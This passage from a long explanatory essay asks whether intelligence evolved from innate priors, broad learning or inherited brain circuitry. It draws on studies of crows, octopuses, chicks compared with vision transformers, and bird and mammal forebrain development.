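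This is a narrow prior, but the crows also learned from others. The tutored pair carried and inserted twigs more often, and in a separate test they preferred whichever of two new objects a person had just handled. There were only four birds, so these differences may not hold for the species. Weir notes in a thesis on New Caledonian crows that none of the hand-raised juveniles made tools as sophisticated as those of wild crows. In some regions, wild crows cut stepped, tapering tools from pandanus leaves. Colbourne and Auersperg (2025) write in *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* that young crows take a year or more to make these as well as adults do. Captive adults already skilled with sticks did not make them when given the leaves.

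A comparison with ravens, which hide food but don't use tools in the wild, suggests where the New Caledonian crows' prior came from. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Young ravens and crows handled objects about equally often. The crows increasingly brought objects into contact with other objects or surfaces, while the ravens did this less from six weeks after leaving the nest. The researchers who made the comparison think that tool use evolved from food hiding, because the two involve similar movements. If so, the prior is narrow but may have taken little search, since selection only had to modify a routine that crows already had.

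The evidence from parrots is thinner. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes six captive hyacinth macaws, four of them hand-raised from hatching, that used pieces of wood to help open nuts. The original observers inferred an innate tendency to hold an object and food in the beak together, but they could not rule out that younger birds had copied older ones.

An animal can inherit a skill and still use it flexibly. Kenward and colleagues compare the crow's tool use to the human predisposition for language, which supports sophisticated thought. On their account, a narrow prior might make general learning easier, because a bird that handles twigs all day has more chances to discover how objects behave.

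### Long childhoods in corvids and parrots

Young corvids spend a long time under their parents' protection. New Caledonian crows, for example, feed their young for many months after they leave the nest. Miller and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of how young corvids' abilities develop, and note that corvids, like primates, receive extended parental care and mature late.

Several of those studies measured object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. Ravens leave the nest at about 40 days. At 54 days they can retrieve a fully hidden object, and at about 110 days they can work out where someone moved an object while it was hidden. Grey parrots reach this stage at about 154 days. Dogs and cats develop faster, but reliably reach only the stage before it.

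Young ravens and California scrub-jays push objects into the ground or other material before they can find anything fully hidden, and they begin to hide food properly at about the age when they can. As with the crows' twigs, the movement comes before the bird can make use of it. Other parts of food hiding depend on experience. When another bird had watched them hide food, adult scrub-jays later moved it to new places, but only if they had stolen food from other birds themselves.

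An ability that appears at a certain age may have matured without much learning. Miller and colleagues think object permanence largely matures this way, whereas skilled tool use needs practice and examples. Familiarity with people can affect the tests. In one experiment, 14 adult New Caledonian crows failed to search where a person had just hidden food. Crows that then practised following food in a moving hand improved, while those that practised self-control did not. The studies are small, with a median of 12 birds, and 45 percent are about ravens.

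Either view easily explains why corvids have a long childhood. If they are general learners with few priors, they need a lot of experience, and parents who feed and defend them give them time to get it. If they depend on specific priors, they adjust those priors to local conditions during childhood, and play and curiosity are among the priors that make them practise. Parental care also reduces the harm from early mistakes, so corvids should need fewer ready-made responses at hatching than animals that grow up alone.

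### Octopuses and cuttlefish without parents

Octopuses have no long childhood under a parent's care. Shallow-water species usually live for one or two years, and females guard their eggs but die after the eggs hatch, according to *Alternative Animal Models of Aging Research*. The young must feed themselves and avoid predators from the start. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes most cephalopods as largely solitary and short-lived. In 2019 Piero Amodio and colleagues proposed that such short-lived animals became intelligent because their ancestors lost their shells and became easier prey. In their account, predation favoured flexible behaviour, but it also made early death so likely that selection no longer favoured growing slowly and breeding late.

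The costly-priors view predicts that octopuses hatch with many ready-made responses, because no adult feeds or teaches them, and with strong biases about what to learn next, because they have only months to learn it. The many-routes view requires a broad learner that can do well on a few months of experience, without the long childhood that Branwen thought a large, slow-learning brain needed.

Young cephalopods seem to begin with fixed responses. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes two ways they may combine these with learning. The young may start with stereotyped responses and become flexible learners as they grow, or they may learn a few important things very early and quickly, as a chick does when it imprints. Octopuses lay between about a hundred and tens of thousands of eggs, so a species can survive with imperfect early responses even if most of its hatchlings make fatal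 mistakes. These deaths also give natural selection many chances to favour better responses.

Cuttlefish provide the best evidence on early learning, partly because their eggs are large. Newly hatched cuttlefish normally prefer shrimp to crabs, but in 2008 Anne-Sophie Darmaillacq and colleagues found that those that had seen crabs from inside the egg preferred crabs. So even a preference present at hatching may come from experience, and a hatchling that hunts well without parents may not have inherited everything it needs.

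The prediction fits older cephalopods less well. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Cephalopod Behavior*, note their "almost complete lack of stereotyped behaviors or fixed action patterns". This is compatible with fixed responses in hatchlings if those responses matter mainly in the first weeks and learning replaces them later. But then the priors that help a hatchling survive may have little to do with an adult's ability to open a jar. Common octopuses, for example, spend their first weeks drifting in the plankton and hunting different prey from the crabs that adults catch on the sea floor.

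A short life need not favour priors over learning. Many biologists have argued that cognition benefits long-lived animals most, because they have more time to make up for the resources spent growing a brain. *Need for speed* argues instead that a short life favours better learning, because an animal with only a year to live benefits greatly from learning in one day what would otherwise take it a month. Deep-sea and cold-water octopuses, which can live for 7 to 10 years, could be used to test these ideas. If lack of time makes octopuses rely on priors, the longer-lived species should hatch with fewer ready-made responses than their shallow-water relatives. If a short life favours fast learning instead, the shallow-water species should need fewer trials to learn a new task.

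### Newborn chicks and vision transformers

Researchers can also test which priors an animal needs by giving its experience to an artificial learner that lacks them. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did this for newborn chicks in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*. In the original animal study, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone in a chamber where the only object was a shape on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, each chick saw this object from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, next to an unfamiliar object. The chicks spent more time near the object they knew, even when the unfamiliar object looked more like the view they had learned than the new view did.

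The artificial learner was a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches and learns which ones to relate. It has no built-in assumption that neighbouring patches belong together. Pandey and colleagues moved a simulated chick around a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 80,000 images at ten per second, a little over two hours' worth. During training, the network made its internal descriptions of images more alike if they came from the same 300 milliseconds, and less alike otherwise. The researchers then stopped this training and tested whether a simple classifier could use the descriptions to distinguish the two objects from new viewpoints. The transformers did as well as the chicks or better.

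The transformer needed little variety in its training images but a lot of repetition. The team roughly estimates that an animal's visual system learns from about ten images a second, or 430,000 in a newborn's first day. The transformer trained on fewer different images than that, but it went through them 100 times. That made 8 million presentations, compared with about 3 million in a chick's first week.

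The transformer had one important prior, that images close together in time show the same thing. This is true in almost any habitat, so the result supports the view that broad priors can be enough. More specific priors still helped, since a convolutional network, which has built-in assumptions about how images are laid out in space, beat the transformer by 7.3 percent on the same task.

The comparison favoured the network in some ways. Its classifier learned from thousands of images labelled with the object's identity, while the chicks had no labels. The model still scored above chance with a classifier that used no labels. The transformer also received its images passively, while a chick decides where to look and walk. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), researchers raised artificial agents in the chicks' environments and let them choose their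 own movements. The agents developed a preference for a familiar object, much like imprinting. But they tended to recognise it only from particular views, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. The agents also varied much more than the chicks in what they learned.

Later experiments strengthened the evidence that chicks learn to recognise objects. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested several more kinds of network. Those that used time as a teaching signal tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks, which suggests that the two learn in similar ways. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes chicks that could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, whereas a chick with a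 complete innate system for recognising shapes should have recognised both.

Chicks nevertheless have priors that the transformers lacked. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that chicks with no visual experience prefer face-like patterns and things that move like living animals. In *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks* (2019), Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara found that chicks of three breeds, soon after hatching, prefer objects that change speed. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports that damage to one forebrain region removed chicks' learned preferences for artificial objects such as coloured boxes. The damage only partly removed their preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, the chicken's wild ancestor, because chicks have a separate innate attraction to features of the head and neck. Such priors direct the chick towards its mother. The transformers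 did not need them because the researchers had put only one object in the chamber.

Some priors that look like detailed wiring may come from learning before birth. In many animals, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes receive any images. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 simulated images of these waves. As in newborn animals' visual systems, the early layers became sensitive to edges, while the later layers became sensitive to shapes and responded to larger areas of the image. Transformers trained on the images in scrambled order developed none of this structure.

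The experiment offers one answer to Zador's storage problem, though it doesn't prove that chicks' brains develop this way. A genome that specifies how to produce the waves and how to learn from them doesn't have to specify each connection. The waves are still a prior, because they shape the learner before it sees anything, but they are a compact one and could help many different animals to see.

### Whether the priors were slow to find

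The costly-priors view also requires that these priors took a long time to evolve. Zador writes that selection shaped brain wiring over hundreds of millions of years, "operating on countless quadrillions of individuals". That figure counts every animal that lived, which may be more than it took to evolve the priors. It would be the same if selection had found a useful prior early and then merely preserved it.

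Some narrow priors seem to have changed fairly easily. The deer mice species are close relatives but dig different burrows, so burrowing changed in at least one lineage after they split. Stick tools evolved separately in New Caledonian crows, Hawaiian crows and the woodpecker finch of the Galápagos, and young birds of all three species develop basic tool use without a tool-using adult. Colbourne and Auersperg point out that all three live on islands and search for food hidden in trees. Most birds that build nests with sticks never became tool users, but this may be because they had no use for tools, since island birds probably faced less competition for hidden insects and fewer predators.

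Other priors may be shared across lineages. Versace and colleagues note that human newborns and chicks both prefer face-like patterns, changes in speed and the movement of living things. If the two lineages inherited these preferences from a common ancestor, they did not need separate searches. If each lineage evolved them separately, that would suggest such preferences are not very hard to find.

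Defenders of the costly-priors view can reply that these are small changes to brains that already learned well, and that the priors that are hard to evolve are broader ones, such as when to explore or which earlier action to credit for a reward. Zador's account of human evolution fits this reply. He thinks the step from a mouse's intelligence to a human's may have been small, and treats the appearance of the neocortex in early mammals as a much larger one. Birds have no neocortex, so they would have needed a comparable advance of their own. This supports the costly-priors view only if both advances consisted of new priors, rather than extra neurons using older ones, and each took a long search.

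## The case that the hard part was inherited from a common ancestor

Crows, monkeys and octopuses share ancestors that may already have been able to learn. On the inheritance view, the hard part of evolving intelligence happened in those ancestors, so the three animals are not fully independent examples of intelligence evolving.

If the inheritance view is right, the case for both other views is weaker. Each clever lineage would be evidence only that inherited learning machinery is easy to enlarge, not that general learning is easy to evolve, and crows and octopuses would not each have needed a long evolutionary search. We still wouldn't know how hard the inherited part was to evolve, because crows and octopuses might look the same today whether it took a few million years or several hundred million.

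### What the ancestor of birds and mammals had

If mammals, birds and fish all have a structure with the same position, connections and development, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestor had it too. Lampreys, which are jawless fish, are especially useful for this comparison because their lineage separated from that of the jawed vertebrates roughly 500 million years ago. Their brains contain most of the main parts of a human brain, with far fewer neurons in each.

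| Inherited component | What it does in living animals | Evidence that it is older than the split between birds and mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Pallium | Processes sensory information and helps to direct movement | Lampreys have one, with areas for vision, touch and movement |
| Hippocampus or its counterpart | Stores memories of places | Fish need the matching region to remember locations |
| Basal ganglia | Select actions and learn from reward | Lampreys, birds and mammals have much the same basic circuit |
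| Dopamine neurons | Signal that an outcome was better or worse than expected | Lampreys also have dopamine neurons that act on the basal ganglia |
| Cerebellum | Adjusts the timing and accuracy of movements | Sharks, bony fish and reptiles have one |

The resemblance extends to individual cell types. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon and deep homology* maps gene activity in the forebrain of a cichlid fish and compares it with that in other species. Some groups of neurons had similar patterns of gene activity in all the major vertebrate lineages. The match with goldfish was particularly strong for inhibitory neurons in the lower forebrain, the region that contains the basal ganglia.

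The history of the upper forebrain is less certain. For about 50 years, most comparative neurobiologists thought that the earliest vertebrates already had a dorsal pallium, the part that became the neocortex in mammals. *The Independent Evolution of Dorsal Pallia in Multiple Vertebrate Lineages* points out that nerve fibres carrying smell information spread through most of the pallium in lampreys, hagfish and lungfish, but that in sharks, most bony fish, reptiles, birds and mammals they do not reach the region usually identified as the dorsal pallium. That region may therefore have evolved several times. This possibility matters more for the earliest vertebrates than for the much later ancestor of birds and mammals.

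Even an inherited pallium could have acquired new functions separately in each lineage. In *Avian pallial circuits and cognition*, Güntürkün (2021) considers the bird pallium as a whole homologous to the mammalian one. But he thinks the nidopallium caudolaterale, the region birds use for executive functions, is not homologous to the prefrontal cortex, although the two serve equivalent functions.

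If birds and mammals inherited the hard part, they should learn from reward in similar ways, using similar dopamine signals and basal ganglia circuits, even where their pallial circuits differ. Lizards and fish should have simpler versions of the same abilities. Recent cell-type studies mostly favour separate origins for the neocortex and the DVR, but separate origins would not refute the inheritance view, because the hard part could lie elsewhere in the brain or in the rules by which connections change.

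### What the ancestor shared with octopuses may have had

The common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses lived much earlier than that of birds and mammals, so vertebrates and octopuses probably inherited fewer parts from it, mostly cells and molecules. Both lineages have neurons that communicate across synapses using many of the same kinds of protein, and both use dopamine and serotonin to modify how circuits behave.

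Some of this equipment is older than nervous systems. Barron, Halina and Klein note in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (2023) that most of the machinery nerve cells need, including the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane, first helped organisms without neurons sense their surroundings and regulate themselves. Even *Stentor*, a single-celled organism, can habituate, meaning it responds less to a harmless stimulus after many repetitions.

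The ancestor may also have been capable of simple associative learning. Researchers have reported it in sea anemones, which have no brain and whose lineage branched off before the vertebrate and octopus lineages split. If all three groups inherited the ability from one source, it predates that split. In a talk on brain evolution, Max Bennett (2024) places associative learning in the early bilaterians, along with the first brain and neurons that classify things as good or bad.

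But anemones could have evolved associative learning separately. Barron and colleagues cite evidence that nervous systems may have evolved at least twice. If cells already had most of the necessary molecules, evolving a synapse that strengthens when two signals arrive together may have required only a small change. In that case associative learning could have evolved repeatedly, as the many-routes view predicts.

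Bennett's account of spatial memory shows how abilities can differ in age. Bennett concludes that early vertebrates could remember places relative to landmarks, because fish and mammals both use the medial pallium to do so. Invertebrates have no counterpart of this region, so any octopus that remembers places in the same way must use machinery that evolved separately. Bennett also cautions that tracing an ability through the human lineage doesn't show that only vertebrates have it.

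### Claims that brain structures are older still

Some biologists think the ancestor also had early versions of particular brain structures. Their evidence comes mainly from worms and insects, but it also applies to octopuses. Vertebrates are equally distantly related to insects, ragworms and octopuses, so any structure that vertebrates and flies both inherited from their common ancestor was also present in the octopus's ancestors.

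In 2010 Raju Tomer, Detlev Arendt and colleagues mapped which genes were active in which parts of the developing brain of *Platynereis dumerilii*, a marine ragworm. They argued that the worm's mushroom bodies and the vertebrate pallium descend from the same ancestral structure. Mushroom bodies are paired clusters of small, densely packed neurons. In insects they store associations, especially between smells and their consequences.

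*Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* summarises some of the genetic evidence. The gene *FoxG1* is active in the front part of the vertebrate forebrain, including the pallium, and at the tip of the worm's brain. *Wnt5/8* is active in the pallium and the mushroom bodies, and in both animals this activity lies on either side of a more central zone where a third gene, *Hh*, is active.

Later recordings are consistent with the comparison but don't confirm it. *Whole-head recording of chemosensory activity in the marine annelid Platynereis dumerilii* reports that cells in the worm's mushroom bodies responded to several chemicals, somewhat later than the main sense organs did. The cells may therefore combine information from those organs, but the recordings don't show that they store memories.

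The main objection is that the comparison rests on two distantly related groups. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution* calls such claims "highly tentative" at best. It also points out that two large groups of segmented worms have nothing like mushroom bodies, which suggests these structures evolved within the segmented worms. But many worms may have lost them, and *Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida* argues for repeated losses of this kind. Even so, as with *PAX6* and the eye, the shared genes may have marked out regions of the ancestor's head before it had anything like a pallium.

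Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth similarly argued in 2013 that the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain, shares a deep homology with the vertebrate basal ganglia. According to *The Tiny Drosophila Melanogaster for the Biggest Answers in Huntington's Disease*, both develop from the base of the embryonic forebrain under the control of related genes, including *Dlx1/2* and *Pax6*. They also have similar functions. The central complex helps the fly start, stop, turn and coordinate its legs. In *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates* (2020), Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues extended the argument for inherited brain-building mechanisms to the midbrain.

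The functions could instead be similar because any animal that moves has to choose one action and suppress the others, and a circuit in which possible actions inhibit one another is a good way to do this. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* suggests that the similarities may reflect general principles of decision-making, since insects and vertebrates evolved separately for so long.

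Biologists also disagree about which structures match. Tomer and colleagues paired mushroom bodies with the pallium, but *Circadian Clock Dysfunction and Psychiatric Disease* cites an argument by Sarah Farris for pairing them with the cerebellum. Jovanoski and Waddell, in *Striking parallels between the dopaminergic systems of flies and mammals*, call the fly's mushroom body a cerebellum-like network with many parallels to the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. They aren't necessarily claiming common descent, and similar function is a poor guide to it, because the mushroom body resembles three parts of the vertebrate brain and the striatum resembles two parts of the fly's.

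Researchers can test these claims on octopuses. If the common ancestor had a structure that became the pallium and the mushroom bodies, the octopus's vertical lobe may descend from it too, and the same combination of genes should be active as the lobe develops. If the similarities reflect general principles instead, the vertical lobe may have a similar circuit built with different genes and cell types.

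### Ginsburg and Jablonka on open-ended learning

An ancestor with simple associative learning, such as connecting one smell with food, would still have been far less capable than a crow. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka distinguish this from what they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with unlimited associative learning can learn about a new combination of features as distinct from its parts, or connect a cue with a reward that comes after the cue has gone. It can also use one learned association to acquire another, so it can build long chains of behaviour.

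In 2010 Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed that associative learning contributed to the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals that began about 540 million years ago. An animal that learns can exploit new foods and places within its lifetime. Its prey and competitors then face new pressures, and selection can favour bodies and senses that suit the learner's new habits.

They think open-ended learning evolved more than once, in vertebrates and arthropods around the Cambrian and later in cephalopods. Their account supports the inheritance view for birds and mammals, which would both have inherited open-ended learning from early vertebrates. Octopuses and vertebrates would have inherited at most a simpler kind of learning from their common ancestor. If three lineages separately evolved open-ended learning from simpler learning, that step was probably not very hard, as the many-routes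 view holds.

If this account is right, fish and lizards should also show open-ended learning, and octopuses should have similar abilities based on separately evolved circuits. But the boundary between the two kinds of learning may be less sharp than the account requires. Barron and colleagues report that some worms with simple centralised brains can manage patterning, in which an animal responds differently to a combination of cues than to each cue alone. Some components of open-ended learning may therefore need only a simple brain.

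### Barron, Halina and Klein's five kinds of brain

Barron and colleagues doubt that the history of cognition should be divided up by ability. If an ability mainly benefits an animal's distant descendants, those benefits can't explain why selection favoured it in the first place. They look instead for changes in how information flows through the nervous system, each of which made new abilities possible.

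They identify five kinds of organisation:

- **Decentralised:** Jellyfish and hydras have nerve nets without a brain, in which nearby sensors and muscles interact.
- **Centralised:** In flatworms and nematodes, a brain gathers information from the senses and sends commands to the body.
- **Recurrent:** In insects, signals also travel back to earlier stages. Activity can persist after a stimulus has ended, which helps the animal to connect events separated in time.
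- **Laminated:** In vertebrates and cephalopods, several loops of this kind work in parallel and influence one another. The term refers to the organisation of the loops, so a bird's brain qualifies although much of its pallium has no visible layers.
- **Reflective:** Human brains can also represent and change their own flow of information to suit a task.

Each change could have begun as a way to do the same work with fewer resources. Linking 20 sense organs and muscles directly to one another takes 190 connections (20 × 19 / 2), while linking each to a central hub takes only 20. Recurrent circuits save space by reusing neurons where a one-way network would need extra layers. Parallel loops then make further evolution easier, because when two pathways contribute to the same task, one can take on a new function while the other keeps the old one.

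A lineage that inherits a new kind of organisation can evolve abilities that it could not evolve before, which gives the inheritance view a mechanism. On this view, birds and mammals should have a similar range of abilities, because both inherited parallel loops from early vertebrates.

Barron and colleagues' account predicts something closer to convergence for octopuses. They group octopuses with vertebrates, although octopuses are more closely related to insects. Either the common ancestor of all three had parallel loops and insects lost them, or vertebrates and cephalopods evolved them separately. Separate evolution seems more likely if that ancestor had a simple brain. The evidence for placing cephalopods in this group is also weaker than the evidence for vertebrates, which provide the detailed examples of parallel loops. Barron and colleagues say their explanations of how these changes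 could have happened are speculative.

### Byrnes's inherited learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that might work like a brain, argues that birds and mammals inherited a learning algorithm from a common ancestor. *My computational framework for the brain* (Byrnes, 2020) describes the pallium of birds and lizards as homologous and functionally equivalent to the neocortex. He includes this claim in a general picture of the brain and does not try to prove it there.

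In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes proposes that the pallium, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless to the animal until learning has adjusted their connections. In his account, the brainstem and hypothalamus do not learn this way. They produce innate reactions from birth and send the rewards and error signals that train the rest of the brain.

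Learning from scratch still involves priors, because the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed of learning in each region are innate. More specific priors come mainly from the brainstem and hypothalamus. A squirrel and a human could have much the same learning algorithm, but the squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts and the human's for gaining social status. The skilled newborns that Zador describes also fit this account if their early skills come from the brainstem or from learning before birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and makes them run.

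As part of his evidence, Byrnes cites a review by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who conclude that the human cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gradually begins to do so over the first year and beyond. He also points to circuits in the cerebellum, hippocampus and much of the neocortex that spread their inputs over many small cells. He thinks the fine connections in these circuits are partly random, as they seem to be in the fly's mushroom body, where genetically identical flies have different wiring. Evolution cannot specify what to do with the output of a randomly wired cell, so the next stage has to learn it.

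A commenter on the post objected that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything, and asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start. Byrnes allows for learning before birth and suggests that waves of activity in the retina could serve as training data. Pandey and colleagues showed that this can work in principle by training transformers on simulated waves. In a real animal, it is still hard to tell how much of the early structure comes from such learning and how much from genetic instructions.

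In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes argues that the earliest vertebrates already had a simpler learning algorithm, guided by a simpler brainstem and hypothalamus, and that flexible behaviour then required a much larger learning system. He notes that the telencephalon, mostly the pallium and striatum, makes up 87 percent of brain volume in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 77 percent in some parrots, 51 percent in chickens, 45 percent in crocodiles and 22 percent in frogs. This pattern fits the idea that intelligence depends on a larger learning system, but it is weak evidence of inheritance, because learning systems that evolved separately would also need to be large.

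Byrnes's hypothesis predicts that the neocortex and the bird pallium follow the same learning rules, and that birds and mammals differ mainly in the size of their learning systems, their large-scale wiring and their innate rewards. If the two kinds of pallial circuit evolved separately, birds and mammals could still have inherited a simpler learning algorithm from their common ancestor, but the later improvements to it would be convergent.

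The prediction for octopuses is less clear. Byrnes thinks the fly's mushroom body and the mammalian cortex may be homologous, in which case octopuses could have inherited an early version of the same learning system. But he judges in *Dopamine supervised learning in mammals and fruit flies* that the mushroom body's resemblance to the cerebellum is almost certainly convergent. If so, a similar learning circuit evolved at least twice, and octopuses could also have evolved one independently.

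## Whether birds and mammals built their forebrains independently

The common ancestor of birds and mammals had a pallium, but biologists disagree about how much of today's circuitry was already in it. If the ancestor had the circuits now found in the neocortex and the DVR, the crow and monkey lineages enlarged circuits they had both inherited. If those circuits evolved later and separately in each lineage, birds are closer to an independent case of intelligence evolving.

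### Karten's circuits and Puelles's embryos

In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traced the connections in pigeon brains, and later in the brains of owls, chickens and other birds. Anatomists at the time thought that the DVR was involved only in reflexive movements. Karten found that its neurons were connected in much the same way as those of the neocortex. In 1969 he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. Quanta Magazine reports that this view dominated the field for decades.

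The circuit has three stations. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a deeper brain region that relays information from the senses. The second combines these signals, and the third sends the result out of the pallium to regions such as the brainstem. Birds have one version in the DVR and another in the hyperpallium, a region at the top of the forebrain. The table shows where the stations lie, based on *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025).

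| Station | Neocortex | DVR (visual circuit) | Hyperpallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium | Intercalated part |
| Combines them | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Sends output from the pallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

A few decades after Karten, Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded, contrary to Karten, that the DVR and the neocortex had evolved separately. In his model, the embryonic pallium has four zones, and each produces its own set of adult structures. The neocortex grows from the dorsal zone, while the DVR grows from the lateral and ventral zones. In mammals, those two zones produce structures such as the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex, and parts of the amygdala and the smell-processing cortex. The hyperpallium grows from the dorsal zone,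 so it is a better candidate for a bird counterpart of the neocortex.

Karten and Puelles also disagreed about what counts as homology. For Karten, neurons that form in different parts of the embryo can still be homologous if they have the same identity and the same place in a circuit. Puelles counted structures as homologous only if they grow from the same embryonic zone. These criteria can classify the same region differently, and Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, give the example of the nidopallium caudolaterale, which birds use for executive functions. It belongs with the amygdala if classified by embryonic zone, but could count as cortex if classified by its circuits.

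### Layers and columns in the adult bird brain

Karten's case became stronger in 2020, when Stacho, Herold and colleagues mapped the nerve fibres of the bird pallium in much more detail in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*. They used polarised light to image the fibres in three dimensions, then traced the connections between cells. They found column-like circuits that repeat across the hyperpallium and the sensory parts of the DVR. Other fibres cross the columns at right angles, linking them to one another and to regions that handle more abstract information. The neocortex has a similar grid of layers and columns.

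The grid covers all the sensory areas, which make up more than half of the pallium's volume. It looks nearly identical in pigeons and barn owls, which are distantly related. It differs from the neocortex in that its input station receives heavy feedback from the rest of the circuit, whereas layer 4 of the neocortex receives little. The DVR also has no output layer within the grid and sends its output through the arcopallium, a separate cluster of cells.

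Stacho and colleagues thought it likely that birds and mammals had both kept and modified a small circuit from their common ancestor. Güntürkün was one of the team, but four years later he, Pusch and Rose argued that the DVR's part of the grid must have evolved convergently, because it grows from different embryonic zones from the mammalian circuit. Researchers have used the same fibres as evidence for both positions. Adult wiring alone can't show which is right, because two circuits may look alike through inheritance or because they do the same job.

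### The order in which neurons form

In February 2025 *Science* published three papers on the question. Two combined Karten's and Puelles's approaches by tracing how cells develop in the embryo and where they end up. In one, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied chicks, mice and geckos. They injected embryos, or pregnant mice, with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. Neurons that formed around then kept this chemical label, so the researchers could later see where they had settled.

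In the mouse neocortex, output neurons form first and the neurons of layers 2 and 3 form last. In the chick's DVR, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form end up outside the visual circuit. The chick's hyperpallium differs from both. Most of its neurons form in the middle and late stages, and neurons from both stages settle in all three stations, so when a neuron forms does not predict its function.

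The geckos had both sequences. Output neurons form first in the gecko's dorsal cortex, a layered region at the top of its pallium, as they do in mice. Input neurons form first in its DVR, as they do in chicks. This part of the study used only eight embryos, too few for statistical tests. If the result holds, the common ancestor of lizards and birds probably already had a DVR that developed in this order. Geckos have a similar DVR circuit but lack a crow's abilities, so the basic circuit can't explain the difference. It is also possible that a simple dorsal circuit is older still, since geckos and mice share the dorsal sequence, and that birds changed how it develops.

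Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then compared gene activity in about 3,100 chick neurons and 3,600 mouse neurons that had formed early. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, form the three stations of the circuit. Inhibitory neurons restrain and time this activity. The researchers sorted the cells of both species by similarity into six excitatory groups and four inhibitory groups. Four of the excitatory groups, but none of the inhibitory ones, consisted almost entirely of cells from one species.

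The stem cells behave differently as well. In the mouse, a single stem cell can produce every type of excitatory neuron in a cortical circuit, whereas the chick's DVR needs stem cells in at least two places to do the same.

The argument for convergence assumes that if two animals inherited the same circuit, their embryos should still build it in a similar way. The cerebellum supports this, since its neurons form in much the same order in birds, mammals and reptiles. But selection acts mainly on whether the finished circuit works, so the way embryos build it could change over 320 million years while the circuit stayed the same. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and say their methods can't rule it out. They consider convergence the simpler explanation because they know of no accepted case of a homologous brain circuit whose development differs so much.

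They also point out that nobody has confirmed such three-station circuits in the pallium of fish or amphibians. This is weaker support, because it suggests only that the circuit arose after the amphibian lineage split off. It could still have arisen once, in the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals.

The team also simulated the growth of each circuit by adding neurons to a network at the rates seen in the embryos. The chick and mouse networks developed similar spontaneous activity despite their different schedules. Since the simulated neurons had random connections, this shows only that different schedules can produce similar overall activity, not that the real circuits compute the same things.

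In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. The comparison is useful because those wings evolved only partly independently. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but the wings of both are modified from a forelimb they had inherited.

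### Which cell types are old and which are new

A broader survey of cells helps distinguish the inherited parts of the pallium from the newer ones. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) recorded which genes were active in about 92,000 cells from adult chickens and 142,000 from chick embryos at eight stages. They compared these with cells from mice and green anole lizards.

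Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse, though sometimes in a different location. One type that mice have in a small part of the amygdala is abundant throughout the chicken's pallium.

The results for excitatory neurons were more mixed. Several types in the hippocampus matched across all three species, as did one type in the mesopallium (part of the DVR) that corresponds to neurons in the mammalian claustrum. Other mesopallial neurons resembled those in the deepest layers of the neocortex. This was unexpected because the mammalian cells they most closely resemble send signals to the thalamus, while the bird cells mostly connect within the forebrain.

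The neurons that receive sensory input in the nidopallium, another part of the DVR, most resembled neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex, which processes smell. Karten's theory predicts that they would resemble neurons in layer 4 of the neocortex. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that these nidopallium neurons may descend from ancient smell-processing cells. Only the input region of the hyperpallium seemed to contain true counterparts of neurons in layers 4 and 5.

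Perhaps the most surprising result is that several kinds of neuron in the nidopallium and the hyperpallium of adult chickens are almost impossible to tell apart by gene activity, although the two regions grow from different embryonic zones. In embryos, these neurons are still mostly distinct on day 19, a day or two before hatching. Zaremba and colleagues found no sign that cells migrate between the regions. They think the cells become alike soon after hatching, when both regions begin to receive far more sensory information. *Neural progenitors, patterning and ecology in neocortical origins* describes an earlier proposal that the two regions resemble each other because both use the same developmental programs.

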